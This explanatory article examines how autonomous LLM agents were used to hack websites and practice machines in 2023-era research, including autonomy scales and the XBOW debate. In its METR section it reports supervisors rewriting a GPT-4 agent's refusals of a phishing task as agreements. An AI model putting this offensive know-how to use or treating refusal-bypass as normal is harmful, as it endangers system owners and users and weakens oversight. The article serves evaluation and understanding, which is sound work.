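# Autonomous AI cyberattacks: what the GPT-4-era website-hacking experiments showed, and how much people did

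## Websites, agents and the points where people take part

An autonomous AI cyberattack, loosely defined, is an attack on a computer system in which an AI system works out and takes the steps that a human hacker would otherwise take. The idea drew press attention in early 2024, when Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* that GPT-4 had broken into test websites without human feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the most capable large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. People still built the websites, wrote the instructions and set the goals. Judging how much of such an attack comes from the machine and how much from people takes some knowledge of how websites fail and how a program that only produces text can act on one.

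### Browser, server and database

A visitor's computer runs a browser, and another computer, the server, holds the website. When the visitor clicks a link or submits a form, the browser sends a request to the server, which sends back a response, usually a page. MDN's *Introduction to the server side*, part of a beginners' course for web developers, distinguishes static from dynamic sites. A static site returns the same stored file to everyone who requests it. On a dynamic site, a program on the server interprets the request, reads what it needs from a database, inserts the data into a page template and sends back the finished page. Large online shops work this way because writing a separate page by hand for every product would be impractical.

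A website's front end is the part that visitors see and use, and its back end is the part on the server. Code in the browser has little or no access to the rest of the visitor's computer, while code on the server has full access to the server's operating system. Server code also controls who may see what. For example, a program on a bank's server checks who a customer is so that she sees only her own account.

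To make that check, the server has to recognise her from one click to the next, because it handles each request separately. Rutgers' *Web security*, a set of university course notes, describes the usual solution. At login the server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing an identifier for the session, and the browser returns the cookie with every later request. Anyone who obtains the identifier can use the session, which is why some attacks target the visitor's browser rather than the server.

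### Vulnerabilities and exploits

The *Advent Glossary* (2018) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process. For websites, a narrower definition is enough. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is the input or code that uses the mistake.

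Imagine a library that keeps its books in locked stacks. A reader writes a title on a slip, and a clerk fetches the book. This particular clerk does whatever the slip says. One day a reader adds, under the title, a request for the membership list, and the clerk brings that too. The clerk's habit is the vulnerability and the slip is the exploit. (The slip corresponds to a form on the front end, the clerk to the program on the server, and the stacks to the database.)

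According to MDN's *Website security*, attacks succeed most often when a site puts too much trust in data from the browser. *Canonical web security attacks*, a University of Illinois Chicago course text, explains that visitors control much of what reaches the server, so the server has to check all of it.

Fang and colleagues tested fifteen flaws, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | How many of the fifteen |
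|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Text from a visitor reaches the database as a command (SQL is a language for querying databases) | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting and similar script attacks | An attacker's script ends up in a page of the site, and other visitors' browsers run it as if the site's owner had written it | 3 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A logged-in user's browser submits a request that the user never meant to make | 1 |
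| Scripting and request forgery combined | A script in a page makes an administrator's browser submit such a request | 1 |
| Mishandled files, templates and addresses | The server runs a visitor's file or text as code, or opens an internal page on the visitor's behalf | 4 |
| Weak logins and permission checks | The site allows endless password guesses, or treats an ordinary visitor as an administrator | 2 |

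All fifteen are flaws in the websites themselves. Fang and colleagues left out attacks on the people who run a site, such as phishing, where a message tricks someone into giving up a password.

These mistakes are still common. The American non-profit MITRE ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and cross-site request forgery third in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The ranking drew on 39,080 catalogued vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). But flaws of the same type can vary widely in how hard they are to exploit. Fang and colleagues rated one of their four SQL injection flaws easy, one medium and two hard. An agent that can exploit "SQL injection" may therefore have managed a textbook exercise or something that would take a professional some effort.

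### Planted, known and unknown flaws

Many tests of AI hacking use capture-the-flag challenges, a format from competitions between human hackers. The organiser builds a small system with a deliberate flaw and hides a piece of text, the flag, where only someone who has exploited the flaw should be able to read it. Submitting the right text solves the challenge, so a computer can do the marking. Contestants know from the start that there is a flaw and that someone thinks it can be found, which an attacker can't assume about a real website. Fang and colleagues point out that many real websites are static or come from secured templates, and so are not vulnerable.

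The same flawed product may be running in thousands of organisations, so defenders need a shared way to refer to the flaw. They use a public catalogue kept by the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, which has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the program's *About CVE*. After someone discovers a flaw, an authorised organisation creates the record, which consists of a number, a brief description and references such as security advisories, according to the program's *About CVE Records*. Attackers and AI agents can read these records too.

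A known flaw, or one-day, is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that some system owners have not yet patched. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes that figure from the security firm Rapid7. Owners often take longer than a week to install a fix. *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), the University of Illinois's account of the website research, cites an Axios story that some IT teams take as long as a month to patch a critical flaw.

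A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor does not know about. Some experimenters use the term more loosely for any flaw they did not describe to the agent. This can mislead, because such a flaw may have been public for years and the model may have learned about it from its training text. Finding it is still harder than working from a description, but it is not equivalent to finding a flaw that nobody has reported.

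### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own can write a command but cannot run it. Fang and colleagues note that, without tools, another actor, such as a person, would have to perform each action and type the result back in. An agent is a language model connected to tools by a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. This program, together with the tools, instructions and documents that people put around the model, is called the scaffold, though some developers call it a harness.

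Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. His example is a harmless one, in which a user wants a diagram added to a project's description file. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The program assembles a text, the prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request.
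2. The model processes the prompt and produces new text. It can be a final answer, but here it is a request to use a tool: open the description file.
3. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the end of the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now has the file's contents to work with and can propose the next action.

The passes continue until the model produces a message with no tool request, and control then returns to the user. The loop is not specific to software development or hacking. If the tool is a browser controlled by a program, the model can propose opening a page or filling in a form, and the result it receives is the text of the next page.

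In Codex, every request to the model includes the conversation history, because Bolin's team chose not to rely on OpenAI's servers to keep it. An agent can therefore change course after a failed attempt because the record of the failure is part of the text from which the model produces its next action. Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When a conversation gets close to that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

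One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Whether a person sees any of them before they run depends on the scaffold. The prompt in Codex includes rules on when to ask the user's permission for a command. The user can also change the approval setting partway through, so the same model in the same loop can run with or without a person checking its commands.

### Why evidence published in 2024 is 2023-era

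The parts for such an agent became widely available during 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year and opened it to all developers in July, according to OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). On 6 November the company added the Assistants API, a service for building "agent-like experiences". It let a model run code in a closed environment, look things up in documents and call functions the developer had defined. It also kept track of the conversation, so developers didn't have to.

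Fang and colleagues built their GPT-4 agent on that service. Adams recounts that the press was covering their results by February 2024. A follow-up paper came out in April. The papers are dated 2024, but the evidence is 2023-era in the sense that the model and agent tools behind it date from 2023.

Researchers can no longer repeat the website experiment with its original parts through OpenAI's standard service, because OpenAI has retired both the Assistants API and GPT-4. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed shutdown dates of 26 August 2026 for the Assistants API and 23 October for GPT-4. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 on the October date, and by November OpenAI no longer listed either product among its upcoming shutdowns. Researchers can test newer models on similar websites, but that answers a different question. For the same reason,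 GPT-4's failures in 2024 are poor evidence of what agents cannot do in late 2026. The experiments' account of who did what remains more relevant, because a newer model still needs someone, or something, to give it tools and a target.

### Six points where a person can take part

People can contribute to an agent's attack at six points, which the following sections examine. The website experiment provides a first example of each.

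1. Preparing the scaffold. Someone writes the connecting program, chooses the tools and drafts the instructions. Fang and colleagues also gave their agent six public documents about web hacking.
2. Describing the flaw. The operator, meaning the person or group that starts the agent and sets its goal, can hand over a CVE record, name only the type of flaw, or give no hint. Fang and colleagues did not name the flaw.
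3. Carrying out commands. With a plain chatbot, a person copies each command into a computer and pastes the result back. In the website experiment a program did this.
4. Choosing the goal and the target. Fang and colleagues set a goal for each flaw, such as stealing private user information, and supplied the website to attack.
5. Approving or correcting during the run. A person might confirm each risky command, or offer a hint when the agent gets stuck. Fang and colleagues gave no feedback.
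6. Ending the run or using its result. Somebody may stop the agent, judge whether it succeeded, or decide what to do with whatever it obtained. Here OpenAI's service imposed a ten-minute limit, and Fang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the agent had not reached the goal by then.

In an unattended run, no person gives feedback, approves steps or carries out commands between the start and the end. The website experiment was unattended in this sense, unlike an attack in which a person types in a chatbot's suggestions. But a run can be unattended even if people did a lot of work beforehand. For example, an operator could build an elaborate scaffold, describe the flaw in detail and pick a target known to be vulnerable before starting the run.

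Counting the points at which a person was involved is a poor measure of how much people did, because some contributions are far larger than others and help at one point can remove the need for it at another. An agent given a precise description of a flaw doesn't have to search for one. If a person writes instructions before the run telling the agent to drop an unpromising approach and try a different one, the agent needs less supervision during the run.

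## What makes an attack automated or autonomous

People use "autonomous" for at least three properties of AI agents, and an agent can have one without the others. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies define agents differently. OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", stresses working without a person. Anthropic's definition, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", is closer to adaptation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, quote a 1997 definition in which an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", so it also has its own aims.

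For a cyberattack, the three properties come to this:

- The agent runs unattended. No person takes part between the start and the end.
- The agent adapts. It changes what it does next because of what it has just found.
- The agent chooses its own target or aim. It decides whom to attack, or what the attack is for.

Fang and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could "autonomously" hack websites, which they explain as working without human feedback. They also stress that GPT-4 changed its actions in response to the website. In several cases it tried one attack, found that it failed, and went back to try another. The researchers supplied the targets, even when they later tried the agent on real websites, so "autonomously" did not include choosing them.

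Agents can have more or less choice over their targets. Any hacking agent picks which page or form to try first, and an agent inside a company's network may pick which computer to attack. Choosing the company, or deciding to attack anyone at all, is a much larger step. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that agents for penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses) select targets independently, which could mean either choosing within a system or choosing whom to attack.

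### Where automation ends

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), a roboticist at the Spanish firm Alias Robotics, argues in *Cybersecurity AI* that security vendors confuse automation with autonomy. His example of automation is a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. It needs no person, but it only carries out a predefined task. An autonomous system can also run unattended, but in his usage it adapts its actions to situations that its designers never explicitly programmed.

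Usage in robotics varies, although he presents this distinction as settled there. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a robotics definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. The welding robot would easily meet that definition.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, are closer to Mayoral-Vilches. In a passage that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, they hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. This test is awkward to apply to a language model, which brings a lot of knowledge from its training. The website agent could also consult its hacking documents. It still had to work out from the site itself which of this knowledge applied, which is a real but limited kind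 of autonomy.

It seems clearest to use "automation" only for carrying out a task without a person, following a procedure fixed in advance. Autonomy is then a matter of degree, and anyone making a claim about it should specify which of the three properties they mean.

### Six levels for security tools

Researchers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale derived from it is SAE J3016, the car industry's levels of self-driving, which Mayoral-Vilches adapted to security. He considers four tasks: planning, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and mitigating them with countermeasures.

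| Level | Name | Tasks the system does itself | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | None | None (he thinks it impossible in practice) |
| 1 | Manual | None | Metasploit, a toolkit for delivering exploits |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Planning | PentestGPT, which in 2023 left people to carry out the commands |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Planning, scanning, exploiting | AutoPT and VulnBot, two research agents |
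| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Planning, scanning, exploiting, mitigating | CAI, an open-source framework for building security agents |
| 5 | Autonomous | Planning, scanning, exploiting, mitigating | None yet |

The scale is useful for judging advertising claims because it shows that a tool can do quite a lot by itself and still depend on people for checking, unusual cases and strategy. It works less well for classifying attacks.

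The main problem with the scale is that it counts mitigation, which an attacker doesn't need. Someone can steal a customer database without repairing the flaw that let them in, though some intruders do repair it to keep rivals out. Suppose an agent picks its own victims, breaks in and leaves with the data, with nobody watching. Judged by its tasks, it belongs at Level 3, "semi-automated", because it plans, scans and exploits but doesn't mitigate. A supervised tool that also recommends repairs would rank higher. Up to Level 4, the scale measures how much of a security professional's job a system covers, which is sensible but different from measuring how independently the system works.

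Levels 4 and 5 have the same list of tasks, but a Level 5 system works in all conditions without human intervention. Mayoral-Vilches applies this strictly, writing that "any veto point" rules a system out. He also writes that mandatory human clicks hold a system at Level 3 at most. It is unclear how this fits with CAI, which he places at Level 4 and describes as having a human supervisor over the AI's choices. Perhaps the supervisor may step in but doesn't have to. If so, the scale depends heavily on whether human approval is required or optional, which the list of tasks leaves out.

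Mayoral-Vilches also has a stake in the ranking, because his company develops CAI, which he ranks above all his other examples. *CAI Fluency*, a guide to the framework by Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025), lists the commercial product XBOW, the main target of his criticism, among the closed-source alternatives to CAI. However, he leaves the top level empty and calls CAI "semi-autonomous".

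Later publications from the same group are less consistent. *CAI Fluency* gives a "CAI autonomous system" as an example of independent operation. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) write that CAI's agents work from end to end without human intervention, with optional human oversight. Near the end, however, they write that true autonomy, in the sense of delegated decision-making, is still out of scope in real-world incident response. They also report that by January 2026 PentestGPT had become an agent that could run tasks without human intervention, so its Level 2 classification applies only to the older version.

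### Scales based on the user's role, and separate dimensions

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so they look at what the user does rather than at a list of tasks. Their running example is a single agent that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI and keeps the same model and tools throughout.

1. The user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on demand.
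2. The user is a collaborator, who shares both the planning and the work with the agent.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent leads, and asks for advice and preferences.
4. The user is an approver. The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
5. The user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence.

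The agent's abilities are the same at all five levels, so the developer chooses its level. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with its own four-level scale. An assistant and a fully autonomous agent may use the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. The survey covered 274 papers and found that offensive agents tend to be more autonomous than defensive ones, which often need human approval.

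The website agent rates very differently on these two scales because Mayoral-Vilches's measures the range of work a system does, while Feng and colleagues' measures the user's involvement. The agent planned, scanned and exploited but repaired nothing, which puts it at Level 3 of Mayoral-Vilches's six levels. It would be at or near Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the user had no part in the run after giving the goal.

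Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy, the "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, a person begins to approve or reject its actions, then to give advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. Its autonomy level depends on the least help it needed to do so. For hacking agents, this would be more informative than a success rate alone because it would show which kind of help made the difference. But it would not count help that people had built in before the test, so an agent with expert instructions in its scaffold could score as highly as one that worked everything out for itself.

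Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, the ability to act without outside direction. They separately rate efficacy (an agent's power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how complicated the goals are that it can form or pursue), and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game, while Claude gets a 3.

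An agent that generates its own goals ranks at the top of the goal complexity dimension, not the autonomy one, so by this account an agent could be fully autonomous without ever choosing its own goals. Keeping efficacy separate also helps, because the website agent could do little harm on a closed test site and considerably more on a live one with the same autonomy. But the categories do not fit hacking perfectly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, ones the agent affects only through people, and physical ones. A live server holding medical records is none of these, because an agent can damage it directly without touching any physical object.

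### Four hard cases

The table shows how four cases come out when the three properties are kept apart.

| Case | Runs unattended | Adapts to what it finds | Chooses its own target or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner on a schedule | Yes | Barely | No |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | Only in ways its author had written | The next computer, by a fixed rule |
| Agent that waits for approval | No | Yes | No, unless its user lets it |
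| XBOW in 2025 | While testing a site, by its maker's account | Yes | Within a selection that staff helped prepare |

An ordinary vulnerability scanner checks a website or network against a list of known problems. Happe and colleagues describe such tools as deterministic, meaning that two runs on the same target give mostly the same results. An owner can set a scanner to run unattended every night, so working without people is not what makes an AI agent new. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the difference is that an agent can decide which parts of a site look promising, write an exploit for them and interpret the outcome. The website experiment included no scanner for comparison, so it does not show whether an agent finds more flaws than a scanner would.

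The Morris worm is harder to classify. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released this one in November 1988, and it spread without anyone steering it to thousands of machines, a sizeable part of the internet at the time. It found the addresses of other computers on the machines it had infected and tried a small set of ways into each, moving on to another when one failed. Morris had written all of these methods into the program beforehand, so the worm could not get into a computer that resisted them all. Switching methods looks like adaptation, but the worm had very little autonomy by Russell and Norvig's test because it relied almost entirely on its designer's knowledge.

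Copies of the worm also piled up on the same machines and slowed them until they were unusable, which its author had not planned. This does not show that the worm was autonomous, because an author can lose control of a fixed program simply by misjudging what it will do. An adaptive agent can also stay well within its operator's control.

Unlike the worm, an agent that adapts may work out an entire attack by itself but wait for somebody's approval before acting. How much the approval matters depends on who gives it and how carefully. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users stop reading what they approve. They also say that an agent that needs only one simple approval to complete a task carries about the same risk as one that needs none. Happe and colleagues argue that human approval lets a well-meaning operator prevent accidents, but a criminal operator will just approve.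 If a criminal gives ten approvals without reading the requests, the attack is less autonomous than an unattended one but almost as dangerous.

### XBOW and the argument about human review

The company XBOW makes an AI penetration tester, also called XBOW. In 2025 the company entered the tester in bug bounty programs on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for money. The tester reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the tester as "fully autonomous" and says it "requires no human input". The post also says that the company's security team reviewed the nearly 1,060 findings before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

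People had helped at the start as well. XBOW's staff used language models and some manual work to sort out which systems each program allowed them to test, and built a scoring system to pick out promising targets. This did not always go well, and one program removed XBOW because it did not allow automatic scanners. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, is more careful than the company's post. He calls the system completely autonomous but adds that "you need to decide what you point it at". Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that it was "autonomous within the scope you set for it".

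Mayoral-Vilches concludes from the staff's review that XBOW was not an autonomous hacker. Written out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A system is fully autonomous only if no person takes part in deciding what it does.
2. Someone who can block an output before it takes effect takes part in that decision. This holds even if they look at the output only after the system has finished its work, and even if they never block anything.
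3. XBOW's staff could block any report before it went to HackerOne.
4. Therefore XBOW was not fully autonomous.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and XBOW's own account supports the third premise. The first premise uses a demanding but defensible definition of "fully". Feng and colleagues are more lenient, since they let the observer of a fully autonomous agent keep an off-switch.

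The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which has some merit. If a company's payments need two signatures, the first signatory does not have sole control of the money, even if the second always signs. It would help to know how many reports XBOW's reviewers stopped, but XBOW gives no count. De Moor told CyberScoop that between 0 and 10 per cent of findings were false alarms, depending on the type of flaw, which suggests that the reviewers had some errors to catch but that most findings were real. XBOW also used automated checks to catch false alarms, such as a browser that visited the target site to confirm that an injected script ran.

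The best objection is that "what it does" in the first premise covers two separate activities, XBOW's testing of other organisations' systems and its reporting of what it found. The reviewers could stop a report but not the test, which was over by the time they read about it. So their review made only the reporting less autonomous, not the hacking.

Mayoral-Vilches has a good answer for bug bounties, where the report is the product. A buyer who believes that no one needs to check the findings may cut back on oversight at the wrong moment. XBOW's software and staff together earned its place on the ranking. The company soon softened its pitch. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, still calls the system autonomous but writes that it "augments teams" and is not meant to replace human testers.

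He could also reply with his point that people designed XBOW's instructions and tools. This is true, but it concerns preparation and would count against every system ever built. It gives no reason to think that a check after the run changes what happened during it.

The objection is stronger for a criminal attack than for a bug bounty. If the aim is to copy private data or shut down a server, the harm is done when the agent succeeds, and an operator reading the log afterwards does not make the intrusion less autonomous. Later human work counts as part of the attack when the attack cannot achieve its purpose without it, for example when someone has to search the stolen files for ones worth a ransom.

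## From human-typed commands to unattended runs in 2023

In the first hacking tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a person relayed commands and results between the model and the target. During 2023 several research groups replaced that person with a program. This did not require better models, and some of the first unattended runs used GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor. The people at the keyboard had been doing more than typing, which helps explain what the change meant.

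### People at the keyboard

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested chatbots on thirteen practice machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two training platforms for penetration testers. They divided the work of hacking the machines into 182 subtasks. Certified penetration testers then typed in whatever GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Google's Bard proposed. They had instructions to run each command unchanged, even if they saw an obvious error, and to report the result without comment.

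The testers sometimes did more than type the model's commands. If the model's instructions called for a tool with a graphical interface, the testers used their own knowledge to operate it, then described in words what they had done and seen. They also summarized images in short text. When a command failed because it was meant for an older version of a tool, they adjusted it. This help did not solve the machine for the model, but some of it required more skill than a novice has.

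GPT-4 broke into five of the thirteen machines: four of the seven easy ones, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. Bard broke into two and GPT-3.5 into one. The most common cause of failure was lost context, where the model stopped using what it had found earlier in a long conversation. Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT to deal with this. It keeps a written outline of the whole test and uses separate conversations to plan, write commands and condense tool output. With GPT-4, it broke into six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones.

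A person still carried out PentestGPT's commands and could revise its outline. It is hard to tell how much users contributed this way. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration in which PentestGPT's author himself worked out that a firewall was making a tool fail. A diagnosis like that can keep an attack from stalling, though a demonstration isn't a controlled test.

The success rate also depends on how researchers count successes. Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT five times on each of ten newer Hack The Box machines, and counted a machine as solved if at least one attempt worked. By that rule, it solved five of the ten machines (the paper's totals vary, but its results for each machine add up to five), while 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded.

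In July 2023, Tann, Liu and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Microsoft's Bing on seven capture-the-flag challenges for *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions* (2023). A person put questions to the chatbot, ran the commands it suggested and pasted the output back. ChatGPT solved six challenges, Bard two and Bing one.

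Their worked example is an attack on a web server, which took three questions. The person first asked how to use a particular scanning tool, then ran the scan and pasted in the results. ChatGPT identified two known flaws from them, and the person chose one and asked for an example of an exploit. ChatGPT supplied most of the technical knowledge, but the person broke the problem into steps and decided what to ask next. Bing refused to answer the last question on safety grounds, so its low score is partly due to policy.

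ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5, which had broken into only one of Deng and colleagues' thirteen machines. That result is closer to what the model could do by itself, whereas a person using ChatGPT scored six out of seven. The targets were different, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much the extra help added.

### The first closed loops

Autonomous hacking is older than language models. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a tournament in Las Vegas in August 2016, run by the American military research agency DARPA, in which seven computer systems competed under rules that allowed no human operators. The new element in 2023 was a general-purpose language model choosing the commands.

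In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux computer. The model started with an ordinary user's account, and its goal was to gain an administrator's powers, which is known as privilege escalation. A short script ran each command the model proposed and returned the output, so nobody had to type commands or interpret results.

Happe and Cito write that the script "routinely" gained full control of the machine, but they give no success rate, and in a later paper they describe the successes as occasional. Results varied a lot between runs because GPT-3.5 tended to fix on one aspect of the system, as inexperienced testers do. It searched for one common type of misconfigured program and then made no use of what it found, which the researchers took as a sign of weak planning over several steps. The machine had more than one flaw, so the model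 could succeed without finding any particular one.

Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) designed a stricter test in *LLMs as Hackers*. They built twelve virtual machines, each secure except for one planted flaw. A run ended when the agent had full control or after sixty rounds. In some runs the agent also received a hint. Most hints named only the kind of flaw (for example, that the administrator might be reusing a password), but some were more specific, and two named the file or folder involved. The paper first appeared in October 2023, but the results below come from a revision accepted in October 2025, which includes later models.

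| Attacker | Machines taken over without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Llama 3, the larger version (Meta) | 3 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a running summary of its findings | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Professional penetration tester | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The professional, who had seven years' experience, had about five minutes for each machine and received hints only for those where the first attempt had failed. Of two conventional tools for automatic privilege escalation, one took over two machines and the other one.

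A one-sentence hint from a person doubled GPT-4-Turbo's score and tripled GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These runs were still unattended, because the researchers had put the hint in the prompt beforehand.

GPT-4-Turbo also took over eight machines without a human hint when it summarised its findings after every command. It did equally well when the researchers gave it a much larger context window and up to 120 rounds. Having the model draw its own hints from the output of an ordinary scanning tool helped less, raising its score only from four machines to five, a difference that could easily be luck with only twelve machines. The researchers noticed that human hints led the agent to places it had not considered, such as text files containing passwords, while the scanner's output kept it looking in familiar places.

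A larger collection came from *InterCode* (2023), which packaged 100 challenges from the practice platform picoCTF so that an agent could attempt them in a closed environment. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes the platform as high-school level. Even so, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues concluded in *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023) that the agents had rudimentary security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box". A model connected to a computer no longer needed a person to type its commands, but it was still not a competent hacker. Some of the failures may not have been the agents' fault, since *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* later left out several of the 100 challenges as unsolvable.

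### Supervising instead of typing

Even when a program carries out the commands, people may still watch the run and step in. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes in some detail what such supervisors did. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They gave twelve tasks to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude.

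One of the hardest tasks was to obtain a particular student's university login with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part. The agent received an email account and a debit card. A person checked actions that would affect the outside world before they went ahead, and was also to intercept any phishing email and reply in the student's place.

None of the four agents completed the task. One narrated the steps without carrying them out, and another got stuck looking for the university's logo. A third attempt, by a GPT-4 agent, ran to more than a hundred actions, but the agent researched a different person with the same name and produced an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It then got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting, before reaching the point where someone would have had to play the student.

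During that attempt, the model refused to continue ten times, or in about 6 per cent of its actions. Each time, a supervisor rewrote the refusal as an agreement and let the model continue. The supervisors added no information about the task. Once, someone also scrolled a web page to get around a fault in the browsing tool.

Kinniment and colleagues describe this as "almost no human intervention", which is fair in terms of the time and expertise involved. But without that help, a run might have ended at the first refusal. The researchers were testing what the agent could do rather than what it was willing to do, so it was reasonable to override its refusals. An attacker would also need a way around the refusals to use the agent as the researchers did.

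### One competition, with and without people

By early 2024, researchers had scored models working with people and models running in an automated loop, but mostly on different targets. In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both on challenges from the 2023 qualifying round of CSAW, a cybersecurity event at New York University. The challenges covered areas such as code-breaking, websites and the analysis of compiled programs. Student teams attempted them with a chatbot's help, the researchers did the same under tighter rules, and finally a program ran the models without people.

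| | Students with ChatGPT | Researchers with ChatGPT | GPT-4 in an automated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the model's code | The students | The researchers | A program |
| Help during the attempt | Hints, extra files, outside research | Hints and corrections | None |
| Challenges | 26 | 21 | 26 |
| Attempts | As many as the team liked | Restarts allowed, but three wrong answers in a row counted as failure | Ten for each challenge |
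| Solved | Between 2 and 12, depending on the team | 11 | 12 |

Eight teams of up to three students took part in November 2023. They could search the web, use other software and discuss the problem among themselves, but the solution had to come from the language model, and they had to submit the conversation as proof. All the teams settled on ChatGPT.

Their transcripts give a good idea of how people helped. One team tried to keep out of the way and told ChatGPT that its human partner was "simply a vessel" for passing on information and doing menial tasks. Others contributed more. In one challenge, the flag was hidden in a list of numbers that had to be turned into a QR code, and both teams that solved it told ChatGPT to make one. Another team, which had to take apart an Android app, uploaded the app's files one by one, asked what each did, and requested a program to recover the flag only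 after the team understood how the parts fitted together. Teams also supplied files that ChatGPT lacked, pasted in the output of programs, and assured it that the exercise was legitimate.

In the second arrangement the researchers ran the code, gave hints, and told the model when it was right or wrong, without consulting outside sources. They left out the web challenges, which the chatbots could not reach. ChatGPT solved 11 of the remaining 21, Claude 6 and Bard 2. The paper twice labels these results "fully automated", but reports them in its section on work with human feedback. A small hint could be enough to change the result, as when DeepSeek Coder, a Chinese model, failed one code-breaking challenge with automatic feedback alone but wrote a correct program once someone asked it to generate an image.

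For the automated runs, Shao and colleagues wrote a program that let the model run commands, examine compiled software and check whether a flag was correct. Whenever the model paused for input, the program sent a standard message telling it to continue. A run ended when the model found the flag or gave up, when the conversation grew too long, or after thirty rounds. In the simplest example, a 22-second run, GPT-4 found a flag stored as plain text inside a program. GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges, GPT-3.5 solved 6, and the open model Mixtral solved 5.

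The success rates were similar, at 52 per cent (11 of 21) with human help and 46 per cent (12 of 26) without it, but the two arrangements differed in much more than the presence of a helper. The automated GPT-4 had more tools and ten attempts at every challenge, and a challenge seems to have counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Its success rates for the separate categories work out at only about three attempts in ten. The researchers also excluded nine incident-response challenges from the automated test because these depended heavily on human involvement. That was sensible, but it removed the challenges on which an unattended agent would probably have done worst.

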